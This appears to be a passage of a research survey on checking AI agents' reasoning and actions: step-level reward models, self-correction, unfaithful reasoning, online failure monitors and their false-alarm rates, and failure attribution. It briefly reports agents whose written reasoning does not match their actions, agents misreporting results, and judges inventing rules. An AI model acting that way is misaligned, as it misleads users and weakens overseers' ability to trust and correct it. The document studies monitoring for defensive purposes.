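Some of the wrong actions come from a model that had followed a known correct path up to that step. Others come from complete runs that failed, in which a language model identified the first wrong step and proposed a replacement. Three models then checked the pairs, and people agreed with the results on 96 of 100 samples.

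| Judge | All four subsets | BFCL subset | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM-GRPO, trained for this task | 78.6% | 86.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.1% | 45.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 | 74.4% | 44.1% | 84.5% |
| Reward models for maths or web browsing | 49% to 53% | 37% to 53% | 50% to 55% |

Reward models trained for maths or web browsing scored close to chance, so a model that verifies equations well may not verify tool calls well. ToolPRM-GRPO has the highest average with only 4 billion parameters, but its lead comes entirely from the BFCL subset, and Li and colleagues had trained it on other examples from that subset. The general models did better on the other three subsets combined.

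GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below chance on BFCL, which suggests that they were applying a reasonable rule that was wrong for these tools. In one case, the user wants to copy files into another folder. The correct action is to change folders first, because the copy tool accepts only names in the current folder. The rejected action gives the tool the files' full paths, which would work on an ordinary computer. A judge needs information about such restrictions as well as about what the user wants.

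### Whether tool calls are harder to judge

Sci-PRM is a process reward model for scientific agents that search the literature and run code for chemistry, biology and physics. Zhao and colleagues compared it with general models on judging steps with and without a tool call. GPT-5-mini, one of the general models, had an F1 score of 0.53 on steps with a tool call and 0.83 on steps without one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that general models are much less reliable judges when a step involves a scientific tool.

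GPT-5-mini and Sci-PRM both scored lower on tool-calling steps than on other steps, but much of this gap may come from the test set. Random guessing had an F1 of 0.35 on tool-calling steps and 0.61 on the others, a gap of 0.26. The gap was 0.30 for GPT-5-mini and 0.27 for Sci-PRM, which scored 0.56 and 0.83. F1 depends on how common each label is, and correct steps were probably rarer among the tool calls. The low scores on tool calls are more worrying than the gap, because neither judge was reliable on those steps.

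Running the code helped more than using a better judge. On one set of biology and chemistry tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B judged 51% of tool-calling steps correctly when it only read the code and 86% when it could also run it. Sci-PRM, which also only reads the code, reached 76%. Running the code helped partly because the labelling counted any crash as an error. It also took an average of 283 seconds per query, mostly spent waiting for outside services, while Sci-PRM took less than a second.

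Two LLMs judging search results made opposite mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues mixed real papers with invented ones, Llama 3.2 11B caught only 5% of the invented papers. GPT-5-mini caught 87% but recognised only 18% of the real papers, so an agent using it as a verifier would have discarded most of its genuine sources.

### Exploration that looks like a mistake

The same tool call can be useful, harmless or wasteful, depending on what it returns and whether the agent has already made it. Suppose the refund agent opens a customer's older orders before it answers. The step is useful if one of them explains the complaint and harmless if none does. If the agent opens the same orders a third time, the step is wasteful.

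Fan and colleagues found that neutral steps, labelled 0, were the hardest for both of the judges they analysed in detail, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen3-30B. Both judges tended to be too lenient and often labelled these steps +1. The value of an exploratory step may become clear only later, when the agent uses or ignores what it found. Some judges were also too strict, rejecting sound steps for breaking rules that did not exist.

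This matters for alarms because agents have to explore. A verifier will interrupt good runs if it flags every failed search as an error, but it will miss an agent that keeps repeating itself if it flags none. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training coding agents, has a judge that takes points off when the agent ignores a failed test, misdescribes the result or submits its work anyway, but not for an error message in itself. This rule is easier to apply because the agent's response to a failure is visible in the trace, whereas the value of a search may not be.

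### Steps that code can check exactly

A judge's opinion is unnecessary when a step can be turned into code. The refund agent's inference is an example:

```
(today - delivered).days <= 30
```

For a delivery 17 days ago, the result is true, so the agent was wrong to conclude that the period is over. The same approach works for arithmetic, counting, unit conversions, date comparisons and predictions of what a program will do.

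Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, studied the last of these. They asked four reasoning models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) to give the output of 427 Python programs on 12 inputs each. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the type of input. People then read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and sorted the errors into nine types. The counts below cover valid inputs.

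| Type of error | Example | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Adding 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 and getting 9 | 670 | 48% |
| Indexing | Reading the wrong position in a list | 127 | 9% |
| Misreported output | Working out the right text, then copying it wrongly | 116 | 8% |
| Skipped statement | Leaving out an update inside a loop | 113 | 8% |
| Unverified fact or faulty logic | Treating 2639 as a prime number | 99 | 7% |
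| Misread input | Getting the length of a text wrong | 97 | 7% |
| Control flow | Misjudging whether a condition holds | 89 | 6% |
| Built-in function | Misjudging what a standard Python function returns | 55 | 4% |
| Hallucination | Inventing large numbers instead of computing them | 34 | 2% |

A calculator or a line of code would therefore expose nearly half of the errors. Abdollahi and colleagues tested this on 439 computation errors. They wrote the correct calculation in Python by hand, ran it, and gave the model the result along with the correct part of its earlier reasoning. This left 181 wrong answers, a reduction of 58%.

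The 58% applies only to computation errors, and it measures repair rather than detection, because people had already found the faulty step. An automatic system would have to find the step and write the code itself. In the remaining 42%, some models failed to use the correct value or made a new mistake after receiving it, so a developer should check the revised answer too.

*AdaPRA* (2026) is an automatic verifier for data science agents. The verifier is itself an agent, with its own workspace where it can write and run code. It can read the files of the agent it is checking but not change them. For example, if that agent reports an accuracy for its predictive model, the verifier can recompute the figure from the saved predictions.

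A proof checker such as Lean applies an even stricter check to mathematical reasoning. It accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Developers can also use such tools to produce training labels. *VeriBound* (2026) studies process reward models trained with formal verification tools.

The translation into code or logic is the weak point of all these checks. If the shop's policy counts 30 days from the purchase and the code counts from the delivery, the code will calculate the wrong deadline, even if its arithmetic is correct. Some steps can't be translated reliably, such as a judgement that a customer who writes "just sort it out" would accept store credit.

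### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A correct answer may rest on faulty reasoning, so checking the final answer can't replace checking the steps. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for 15% of 80. The model multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, which should give 16, but it writes 12, the correct answer.

Advani collected 10,734 reasoning traces from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B on maths, science and general knowledge. Three older LLMs judged each step right (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Advani counted a trace as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, 50% of Mistral's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's.

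These figures depend heavily on the scoring rule. One wrong step makes a four-step trace count as flawed, with an average of 0.75, but not a five-step trace, with an average of exactly 0.8, even if the answer depends on that step. The judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.657), and the models are much smaller than those behind most commercial agents.

Human labels from AgentProcessBench show the same problem in a milder form, and some of the models tested were stronger. In successful runs, 14% of steps were wrong on HotpotQA, 12% on GAIA, 8% on the customer-service tasks and 4% on BFCL. Some of these mistakes were probably harmless or corrected later. But an agent that reaches the right answer by luck may fail on the next similar request, and testing only final answers would not reveal that risk.

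### Whether a model can check itself

The cheapest verifier is the model that wrote the reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether asking it to look again does any good.

The best-known negative result comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer a question, review their answer and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The models could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones, so they changed too many of the right ones.

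Huang and colleagues showed that some earlier studies reporting gains had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% on the same maths problems. This result is weak evidence of how well the method works in real use, because a system that already has the correct answers doesn't need a model.

Later work suggests that models often have the knowledge to correct an error but don't apply it to their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. It measured a "blind spot", the fraction by which the correction rate falls when the error is in the model's own answer. For example, a model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning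 was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%.

Tests with planted errors may overstate how well this works. When Tsui presented models with their own errors as somebody else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. In *RiddleBench* (2025), even the reasoning model QwQ 32B recognised only 17.3% of its own flawed reasoning, compared with 44.1% of another model's. The two sets of errors were different, however, and a model's own errors may be harder for it to spot because they reflect what it doesn't know.

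Results from 2026 are more favourable. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the experiment with newer models. The tasks included SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which a solution is hard to find but easy to check, and multiple-choice reasoning questions from the benchmark BBEH.

| Model | SAT, before and after review | BBEH multiple choice, before and after review |
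|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

On SAT problems, review turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its many revisions did not improve its accuracy. Self-checking evidently works best where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

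In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models reviewed their own answers over repeated rounds. They judged the answers correctly 70% to 87% of the time and fixed more than they broke, but as the rounds continued, they became worse at recognising the correct answers still under review. This is another reason to limit the number of rounds.

Stav and colleagues also did not test whether the extra computation would have helped more if used another way. Huang and colleagues had found that a majority vote among nine independent GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2% on school maths, while a debate that used nine answers scored 83.0%. A developer considering self-review should compare it with a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation.

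*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured detection and repair separately by asking older models about maths solutions they had got wrong. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong and corrected 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its own but corrected 29%, presumably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even if the model hasn't recognised its error. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's 82% may partly reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong even when they are right.

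The evidence for outside feedback is stronger. In Abdollahi and colleagues' experiment, Python results corrected most computation errors, and running code raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy as a judge by 35 points. In Advani's study, giving small models the correct source passages improved their reasoning on general-knowledge and maths questions, while asking them to criticise themselves usually made it slightly worse. Rechecking its own reasoning may be enough for the refund agent to detect that 17 is less than 30, but it can't reveal that the delivery date in the shop's database is wrong.

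### When the written reasoning is not the real reason

Anyone who uses a step verifier to check written reasoning assumes that the text is related to how the model reached its answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it is. According to *AhaPro* (2026), earlier studies tested faithfulness by altering the reasoning or cutting it short and checking whether the answer changed. If someone changes "17 days ago" to "47 days ago" in the agent's reasoning and the agent still approves the refund, the approval probably did not depend on that sentence.

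The final answer does not always follow from the written reasoning. In Advani's percentage example, the answer was right although the written steps did not lead to it. The 116 cases of misreported output had correct steps but a wrong answer. Some agents also doubt a tool's result in their reasoning yet repeat it to the user.

A step verifier could therefore approve every sentence of an explanation that the model wrote to justify a decision it had already made. It could also flag a bad explanation for a good decision. A shop should check the proposed action as well as the reasoning. If the agent reasons correctly about order A-17 but then calls `refund(order_id="A-71", amount=40)`, the shop can stop the payment only by comparing the reasoning with the call.

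## Watching a run as it unfolds

The judges in AgentProcessBench could read a finished trace, but an online monitor has only the steps so far. After each step, and before the outcome is known, it either lets the run continue or raises an alarm.

An alarm can mean that the agent has made a mistake, that the run will probably fail, or that the run looks unusual. These can occur separately. For example, if the order lookup is down, the run will probably fail even though the agent has made no mistake. A run can also look normal when the agent has mistakenly refunded order A-71.

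Many monitors score a step together with its tool result, so an alarm about the A-71 refund would come after the payment. Online monitors are better suited to damage that builds up over many steps, for example when an agent keeps repeating a failed search.

Evidence of failure also tends to come late. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs read failed runs and rate each turn's relevance to the failure from 1 to 5. On AppWorld, where agents operate apps through tools, only 11% of turns averaged 4 or more, and the first of these came 63% of the way through the run on average. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the figures were 9.5% and 69%. Human annotators found the same pattern in a sample of 50 runs.

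### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags each correct step with probability *p*, and its false alarms are independent. The chance that it interrupts a correct run of *n* steps is:

```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

| Correct steps wrongly flagged | 10-step runs interrupted | 50-step runs interrupted | 100-step runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

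To interrupt no more than 5% of correct 50-step runs, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one correct step in 1,000.

In practice, false alarms are not independent, because a monitor that wrongly flags one step of an unusual run is likely to flag others in the same run. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checks that each let 98% of successful runs through. Together they let through 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. The error rate per step is therefore not enough to work out how many runs a monitor will interrupt.

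The solution is to set the threshold using whole runs. The developer collects successful runs, records the peak score of each, and chooses a threshold that only a small share of the peaks exceed. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this rule. With 100 successful runs and a false-alarm limit of 10%, it puts the threshold just above the 91st-lowest peak, so nine of the runs would have triggered an alarm.

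This works only if future runs resemble the collected ones, and even then the false-alarm rate stays within the budget only on average. On τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, PrefixGuard actually raised false alarms on between 10.8% and 13.1% of successful runs.

### An auditor trained on labelled mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the online task "online auditing" in *AgentForesight*. Their auditor, AgentForesight-7B, is a 7-billion-parameter language model. After every step, it reads the run so far and either replies "continue" or raises an alarm, naming the faulty step and the agent responsible. It looks for the decisive error, which they define as the earliest step whose correction could have let the run succeed.

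They built a dataset called AFTraj-2K, with 1,158 successful and 1,114 failed runs of multi-agent systems on maths, coding and research tasks. The failed runs came from two sources:

- **Injected errors.** Zhang and colleagues replaced one turn of a successful run with a faulty one and kept the result if the run then failed. The replaced turn is the decisive error. About two thirds of the failures are of this type.
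- **Natural failures.** GPT-5.4 proposed candidate steps in five separate calls, and three more calls checked each candidate. A candidate needed the approval of at least two of the three.

Training had two stages:

1. The model received pairs of prompts from the same failed run, one ending just before the decisive error and the other just after it. It learned to prefer "continue" for the first and an alarm for the second.
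2. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts and penalised false alarms and missed errors. The reward for a correct alarm depended on naming the right agent and on how close the reported step *k̂* was to the labelled step *k\**:

```
step credit = exp(−(k̂ − k*)² / 2σ²)
```

An exact match gets full credit, and the credit shrinks as the distance grows.

The main score, Exact-F1, combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of failed runs in which the auditor names exactly the right step, and precision is the share of all its alarms that name exactly the right step. The test set has 163 failed runs and 169 successful ones.

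| Auditor | Exact-F1 | Failed runs flagged | Exact step named | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 66.4 | 77% | 60% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.6 | 87% | 54% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.7 | 86% | 38% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.4 | 88% | 38% | 85.8% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged more of the failed runs than AgentForesight-7B and identified the exact step almost as often (88 runs to 97). AgentForesight-7B leads mostly because it raised fewer false alarms.

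It also had the advantage of training on labels produced by the same process as the test labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a second copy of its base model on the same labelled prompts by ordinary imitation. The copy's Exact-F1 rose from 21.1 to 61.0, but it raised false alarms on 37.9% of successful runs. Most of the gain in Exact-F1 therefore came from the labels, and most of the drop in false alarms came from the two-stage method.

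An auditor can also name the right step too late. In failed runs, 40% of AgentForesight-7B's alarms came at the decisive error, 35% came one turn later, and 22% came later still. If an alarm counts only when it is immediate and names the right step, AgentForesight-7B caught 29% of failures and DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught 41%. If the alarm can come up to one turn late, the figures rise to 50% and 51%. A one-turn delay matters little in a research task, but it may be long enough for a payment to go through.

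### How far the AgentForesight results generalise

The labels come from injected errors and LLM judges, so a high score may partly reflect skill at spotting that kind of error. AgentForesight-7B did best on the tasks with the most injected failures:

| Tasks | Share of failures that were injected | Exact-F1, AgentForesight-7B | Exact-F1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100% | 78.9 | 49.3 |
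| Maths | 84% | 77.4 | 50.3 |
| Research and other tool use | 31% | 48.7 | 41.8 |

The tasks differ in other ways too, so the injections may not explain the whole gap. But some injected errors are obvious. In one coding run, a tool reports that all tests passed, and in the next turn the testing agent reports an off-by-one error that doesn't exist.

The low false-alarm rate may not carry over to live use either. Zhang and colleagues kept a successful run only if it had no invalid tool call and GPT-5.4 judged every turn to be on track, whereas ordinary successful runs contain failed calls and detours. Three of AgentForesight-7B's four false alarms were on maths runs in which an agent got a wrong result and then corrected it. Such self-corrections are probably more common in unfiltered runs. With four false alarms in 169 runs, the true rate could also be as high as 6%.

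The evidence from outside the dataset is weak. On Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs, the reported step accuracy is 57.69% for AgentForesight-7B and 38.10% for GPT-4.1. These scores appear to use different totals, since no single total up to the benchmark's 184 runs gives both percentages. The first fits 15 of 26. The second fits 8 of 21 or 16 of 42, and 42 is likelier because most of the other models' scores fit totals of 41 to 43. The paper's appendix on metrics does not define the step accuracy reported here.

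One possible explanation is that each model's score covers only the runs in which it raised an alarm. In that case, GPT-4.1 probably named the right step in about as many runs as AgentForesight-7B, and the 20-point lead comes from dividing by fewer runs. Who&When also has no successful runs, so it can't show how often an auditor raises false alarms.

### A monitor trained only on healthy runs

Labelled mistakes are expensive. The statistical monitor that Dubey compared with deterministic checks needs none, only a set of healthy runs. At each step it receives three groups of signals:

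- the step's text, including tool results, which simple code turns into 32 numbers
- four measures of how uncertain the model was about the words it wrote
- facts about the action, such as its type, how long it took, the length of the output and whether there was an error.

A small recurrent network predicts the next step's signals from the earlier ones. Most of its connections are random and fixed, so fitting it takes only 1.7 seconds. The monitor measures how far the actual step departs from the prediction and converts this error to a score *z*, where 0 is typical of healthy runs. It then updates a running sum:

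```
S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)
```

The constant *k* is an allowance for normal variation. The sum falls when a step is less surprising than the allowance and never goes below zero, so isolated surprises fade but persistent ones accumulate. Here is an invented example with *k* = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 4, in which the agent starts to go in circles at step 5:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
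|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| *S* | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The alarm comes at step 8, although no single step was very surprising. The monitor keeps a separate sum for each group of signals and uses the largest, because averaging them could hide a change confined to one group. Like PrefixGuard, it sets the threshold from the highest sums reached in healthy runs.

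The monitor's running sum needs time to grow, so the monitor has a larger advantage when more steps follow the start of a failure. Dubey tested it on 1,002 runs with injected failures against a simpler detector that has no memory of earlier steps. The monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained after the failure began, and 40 points higher when nine or more remained.

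Detection also depends heavily on the type of failure. These are the ranges across nine sets of runs by live agents, though not every set contained every type:

| Failure | Detected |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| One tool error leads to another | 17% to 100% |
| Agent abruptly changes its goal | 66% to 86% in four of five sets |
| Tool returns garbled data | 5% to 50% |
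| Tool returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor detects changes in behaviour well but often misses wrong content. Adding nine signals about the content of tool results, such as how much a result differs from the query, raised detection of content failures from 27% to 58%. On ATBench, an outside safety benchmark, the original monitor detected 51% of runs in which the agent exceeded its permissions and 4% of runs with inaccurate information. It would almost certainly miss the A-71 refund, which differs from a correct refund only in the order of two digits.

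### When the model or the task changes

A monitor that has learned what is normal for one agent may be useless for another. Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs of Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with the same tasks and tools. Its AUROC (the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one) was 0.527, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating the monitor on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

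The temperature setting, the tools and the response times also affect what counts as normal. Developers need to collect healthy runs again if they change any of these or if their provider updates the model.

Dubey also tried the monitor on runs of at least four steps from AFTraj-2K. The AUROC was 0.745, so failed runs tended to score higher. But with false alarms limited to 5%, the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures, about what random alarms would achieve. A monitor with a respectable AUROC can therefore be useless at the threshold a developer would choose. In 61% of the failed runs, the run ended within three steps of the error, and the monitor detected none of these. It detected 51% of the failures where the run continued for at least nine steps after the error, but these were only 7% of failures.

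### Monitors trained on outcomes

Many organisations already know which runs succeeded, even if nobody has labelled the steps. PrefixGuard learns from these outcomes. An LLM works out in advance how to extract fields such as the tool, arguments, result and status from each trace format. A small recurrent network then updates its estimate of the risk of failure after every step, without calling an LLM.

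The developer chooses how far ahead the monitor should predict. With a horizon of three steps, a partial run is labeled positive in the training data only if the run fails within the next three steps. With no horizon, every partial run is labeled with the final outcome. The results below use a nominal false-alarm limit of 10% of successful runs, and the actual rates were between 7% and 12%. "Run left" is the average share of a failed run that remained at the first alarm, counting missed failures as zero.

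| Benchmark | Caught, 3-step horizon | Run left, 3-step horizon | Caught, no limit | Run left, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

In one τ²-Bench run, a customer can't send picture messages. The agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and repeats several repairs, but leaves the phone on a 2G network. PrefixGuard raises an alarm at step 13, seven steps before the run ends in failure. Online monitors are most useful for slow failures like this one.

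PrefixGuard's early warnings may depend partly on how hard the task is. Every task in its test set also appears in its training set, and TerminalBench has 34,397 runs of only 89 tasks. A monitor that recognised a task most agents fail could raise an alarm before the agent had done anything wrong. Huang and colleagues did not measure its performance on new tasks or new agents.

Baidya and colleagues address a different problem with outcome labels. If only a few late turns show that a run is failing, labelling every partial run "failed" teaches the monitor little about where the evidence is. Their model gives each turn *k* a risk score *s* and a weight *π*, and training adjusts both until the weighted sum predicts the outcome:

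```
risk of failure = π₁s₁ + π₂s₂ + ... + π_T s_T
```

The weights on the turns add up to 1, so giving one turn more weight leaves less for the others. Calculating the weights requires the complete run, so a second network is trained to estimate them from the steps so far. The monitor combines these estimates with an ordinary prediction from the partial run. The developer can adjust a single setting, without retraining, to make alarms either earlier or more accurate.

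The monitor's best accuracy in predicting the outcome was 78.8% on AppWorld and 94.3% on ALFWorld, compared with 78.5% and 96.6% for the strongest of three prompted LLMs. However, each decision on AppWorld cost only about $0.000025, compared with $0.03 for GPT-5.2. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed failures equally, so a developer who considers one worse would need to know the rate of each. Baidya and colleagues also did not test the monitor on agents built on unfamiliar models.

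### Anomalous plans and the shape of reasoning

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small network on normal pairs of tasks and action sequences. The network learns to match each task with its own sequence and to reconstruct the sequence from a compressed form. A sequence counts as an anomaly if it fits the task badly or if the network can't reconstruct it well. Each check takes 32 milliseconds.

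Trajectory Guard had an F1 of 0.92 on sequences into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps, while Gemini 1.5 Flash, used as a judge, had 0.95. Some of the inserted steps are easy to notice, such as closing the music app halfway through a request for music charts. Trajectory Guard's F1 fell from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more.

Trajectory Guard also flagged 86% and 92% of the runs in two outside collections, but these contained only anomalous runs, so a detector that flags everything would score 100%. The test covers complete sequences, so it is better evidence for checking a plan before the agent starts than for watching an unfinished run.

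Another signal is how an agent's reasoning moves between broad ideas and fine detail. In *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin trained a classifier on the shape of this movement, and it predicted the failures of the coding agent SWE-agent with an AUROC of 0.89. Using the method to discard weak attempts on science olympiad problems raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 58.2% to 68.0%. But the method did not work on GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions or on reasoning from Qwen3-30B, so a developer would have to test it on each model and type of task.

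### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Ruan and colleagues trained a probe for each of the first six rounds of a run to predict whether the run would fail. The agents ran on models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and had to craft items in a text game or buy products from a simulated shop.

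In the first round, a monitor based on observable behaviour was barely better than chance. It became informative around the third or fourth round, when over a third of the runs had already finished. The probes did at least as well in the first round as the behavioural monitor did in any round. The behavioural monitor used only simple features such as word probabilities, output length and error messages, so a richer one might narrow the gap. Unlike PrefixGuard's test, this one used tasks that were not in the probes' training data.

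A probe that predicts failure in the first round may be detecting that the model has misunderstood the task or that the task is too hard for it, but it can't be detecting a wrong call that comes later. Ruan and colleagues use the probes to save computation by stopping runs that will probably fail. With thresholds set to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded, this saved between 25% and 60% of the generated tokens, depending on the model and task. With thresholds set to keep 95%, it saved between 14% and 45%. Losing one good run in ten is acceptable if the developer can start another, but it would frustrate a customer whose refund request was going well.

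They also calculate how much data a promise about false alarms requires. Suppose a monitor stops none of *n* successful test runs. At 95% confidence, the test then supports a claim that at least this share of successful runs will survive:

```
0.05^(1/n)
```

To claim 99%, a developer needs 299 successful runs with no false alarms. The same formula applies to any monitor. If AgentForesight-7B had raised no false alarms on its 169 successful test runs, the test would have supported a claim of only 98.2%.

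### Access and labels

The choice of monitor depends largely on what the developer can observe and what somebody has already labelled.

| Monitor | Access needed | Labels needed | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | Text of every step | Successful runs, and the faulty step in failed ones | An agent has made a decisive error |
| Dubey's monitor | Step text, tool results and timing | A set of healthy runs from the same agent | The run has become unusual |
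| PrefixGuard | Step text, including tool calls and results | Whether each run succeeded | The run will probably fail within the chosen horizon |
| Baidya and colleagues' monitor | Text of every turn | Whether each run succeeded | The run will probably fail |
| Trajectory Guard | The task and the sequence of actions | Normal runs, and some anomalies to set the threshold | The actions do not suit the task or do not fit together |
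| Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin's classifier | The agent's written reasoning | Whether each attempt succeeded | The attempt is probably wrong |
| Ruan and colleagues' probes | The model's activations | Whether each run succeeded | The run will probably fail |

Developers can't use probes on a commercial model if its interface returns only text. Classifiers that read a model's reasoning are similarly limited when the provider supplies only a summary of it. Dubey's monitor, by contrast, performed almost as well without its measures of word uncertainty, which some providers withhold.

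Success labels can be wrong too. Huang and colleagues took 265 retail runs that τ²-Bench had counted as successful and checked them against five rules, such as cancelling only pending orders. They found violations in 21 of the runs. In a shop's own logs, the A-71 refund would count as a success until the customer complained. A monitor trained on those logs would learn to treat it as a normal run unless the shop corrected the label.

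## Finding the step that caused a failure

When the customer complains that no refund has arrived, the shop knows that the run failed but not which step caused the failure. Researchers call the search for that step failure attribution. It starts from a finished run that is already known to have failed, and developers use the result to decide what to fix, such as a tool, an instruction or a missing check.

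The step to blame may be neither the first mistake nor the one that the customer notices. Suppose the refund run went as follows:

| Step | What the agent did | Role in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up "A17", without the hyphen, and got an error | First visible mistake |
| 2 | Listed recent $40 orders and got both A-17 and A-71 | None |
| 3 | Wrote "the order to refund is A-71" | Decisive error |
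| 4 | Called `refund(order_id="A-71", amount=40)` | Carried the error forward |
| 5 | Told the customer that the refund was on its way | Final symptom |

The agent recovered from the mistake in step 1, so correcting it would not change the outcome. Correcting only step 5 would give the customer an honest message but no money. *DeFA* (2026) describes a similar run. One agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count appeared at step 19. The human annotators blamed step 16.

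### Two definitions of the decisive error

Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed multi-agent runs released in 2025, defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. AgentForesight's live auditor uses essentially the same definition. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it with an outcome *Z* that is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds:

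```
i* = min { i : Z(run with step i corrected) = 0 }
```

The benchmark TraceElephant, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built from 220 failed runs, uses the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

```
t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }
```

The definitions identify different steps when a later step could have corrected the error. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 8, a verifier agent approves it at step 10, and the team gives a wrong answer at step 12. The decisive error is step 8 under Who&When's definition, because the run would have succeeded if the first agent had got the fact right. It is step 10 under TraceElephant's, because the verifier could still have saved the run until then. A developer might address step 8 by giving the first agent a better source, or step 10 by rewriting the verifier's instructions,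 and both changes could be worth making.

Taken literally, TraceElephant's formula would often select the final answer, since some agent could in principle notice the mistake at any earlier point. Chen and colleagues therefore also consider each agent's role, and blame the verifier because its job was to catch such errors. Who&When's definition also requires judgement, because its annotators had to imagine how a corrected run would have continued.

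Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used software to detect when failure became inevitable in simulated customer-service tasks, where success depends on the final state of a database. After each change the agent made, the software checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11%) contained a change that made this impossible. In the rest, the agent had stopped or handed the task to a person while success was still possible.

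The A-71 refund would belong with the 66, because refunding A-17 afterwards does not bring back the other 40 dollars. If the agent had instead ended the conversation without refunding anyone, the error would be a missing step, and no step in the trace would be obviously to blame. Naagarajan and Streif labelled such runs at the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures that replay could confirm, the rule's accuracy was close to chance.

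### Ways to search a finished trace

The paper that introduced Who&When reported best accuracies of 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. The agent is easier to name because a run has fewer agents than steps. But knowing only the agent helps the developer less, since that agent may have acted twenty times.

TraceElephant compares search procedures more fully. The scores below are for GPT-4o when given the complete trace and the correct answer to the task.

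| Procedure | How it works | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | The model reads everything and names a step | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | The model reads in order and stops at the first step it considers the source | 60.9% | 16.7% |
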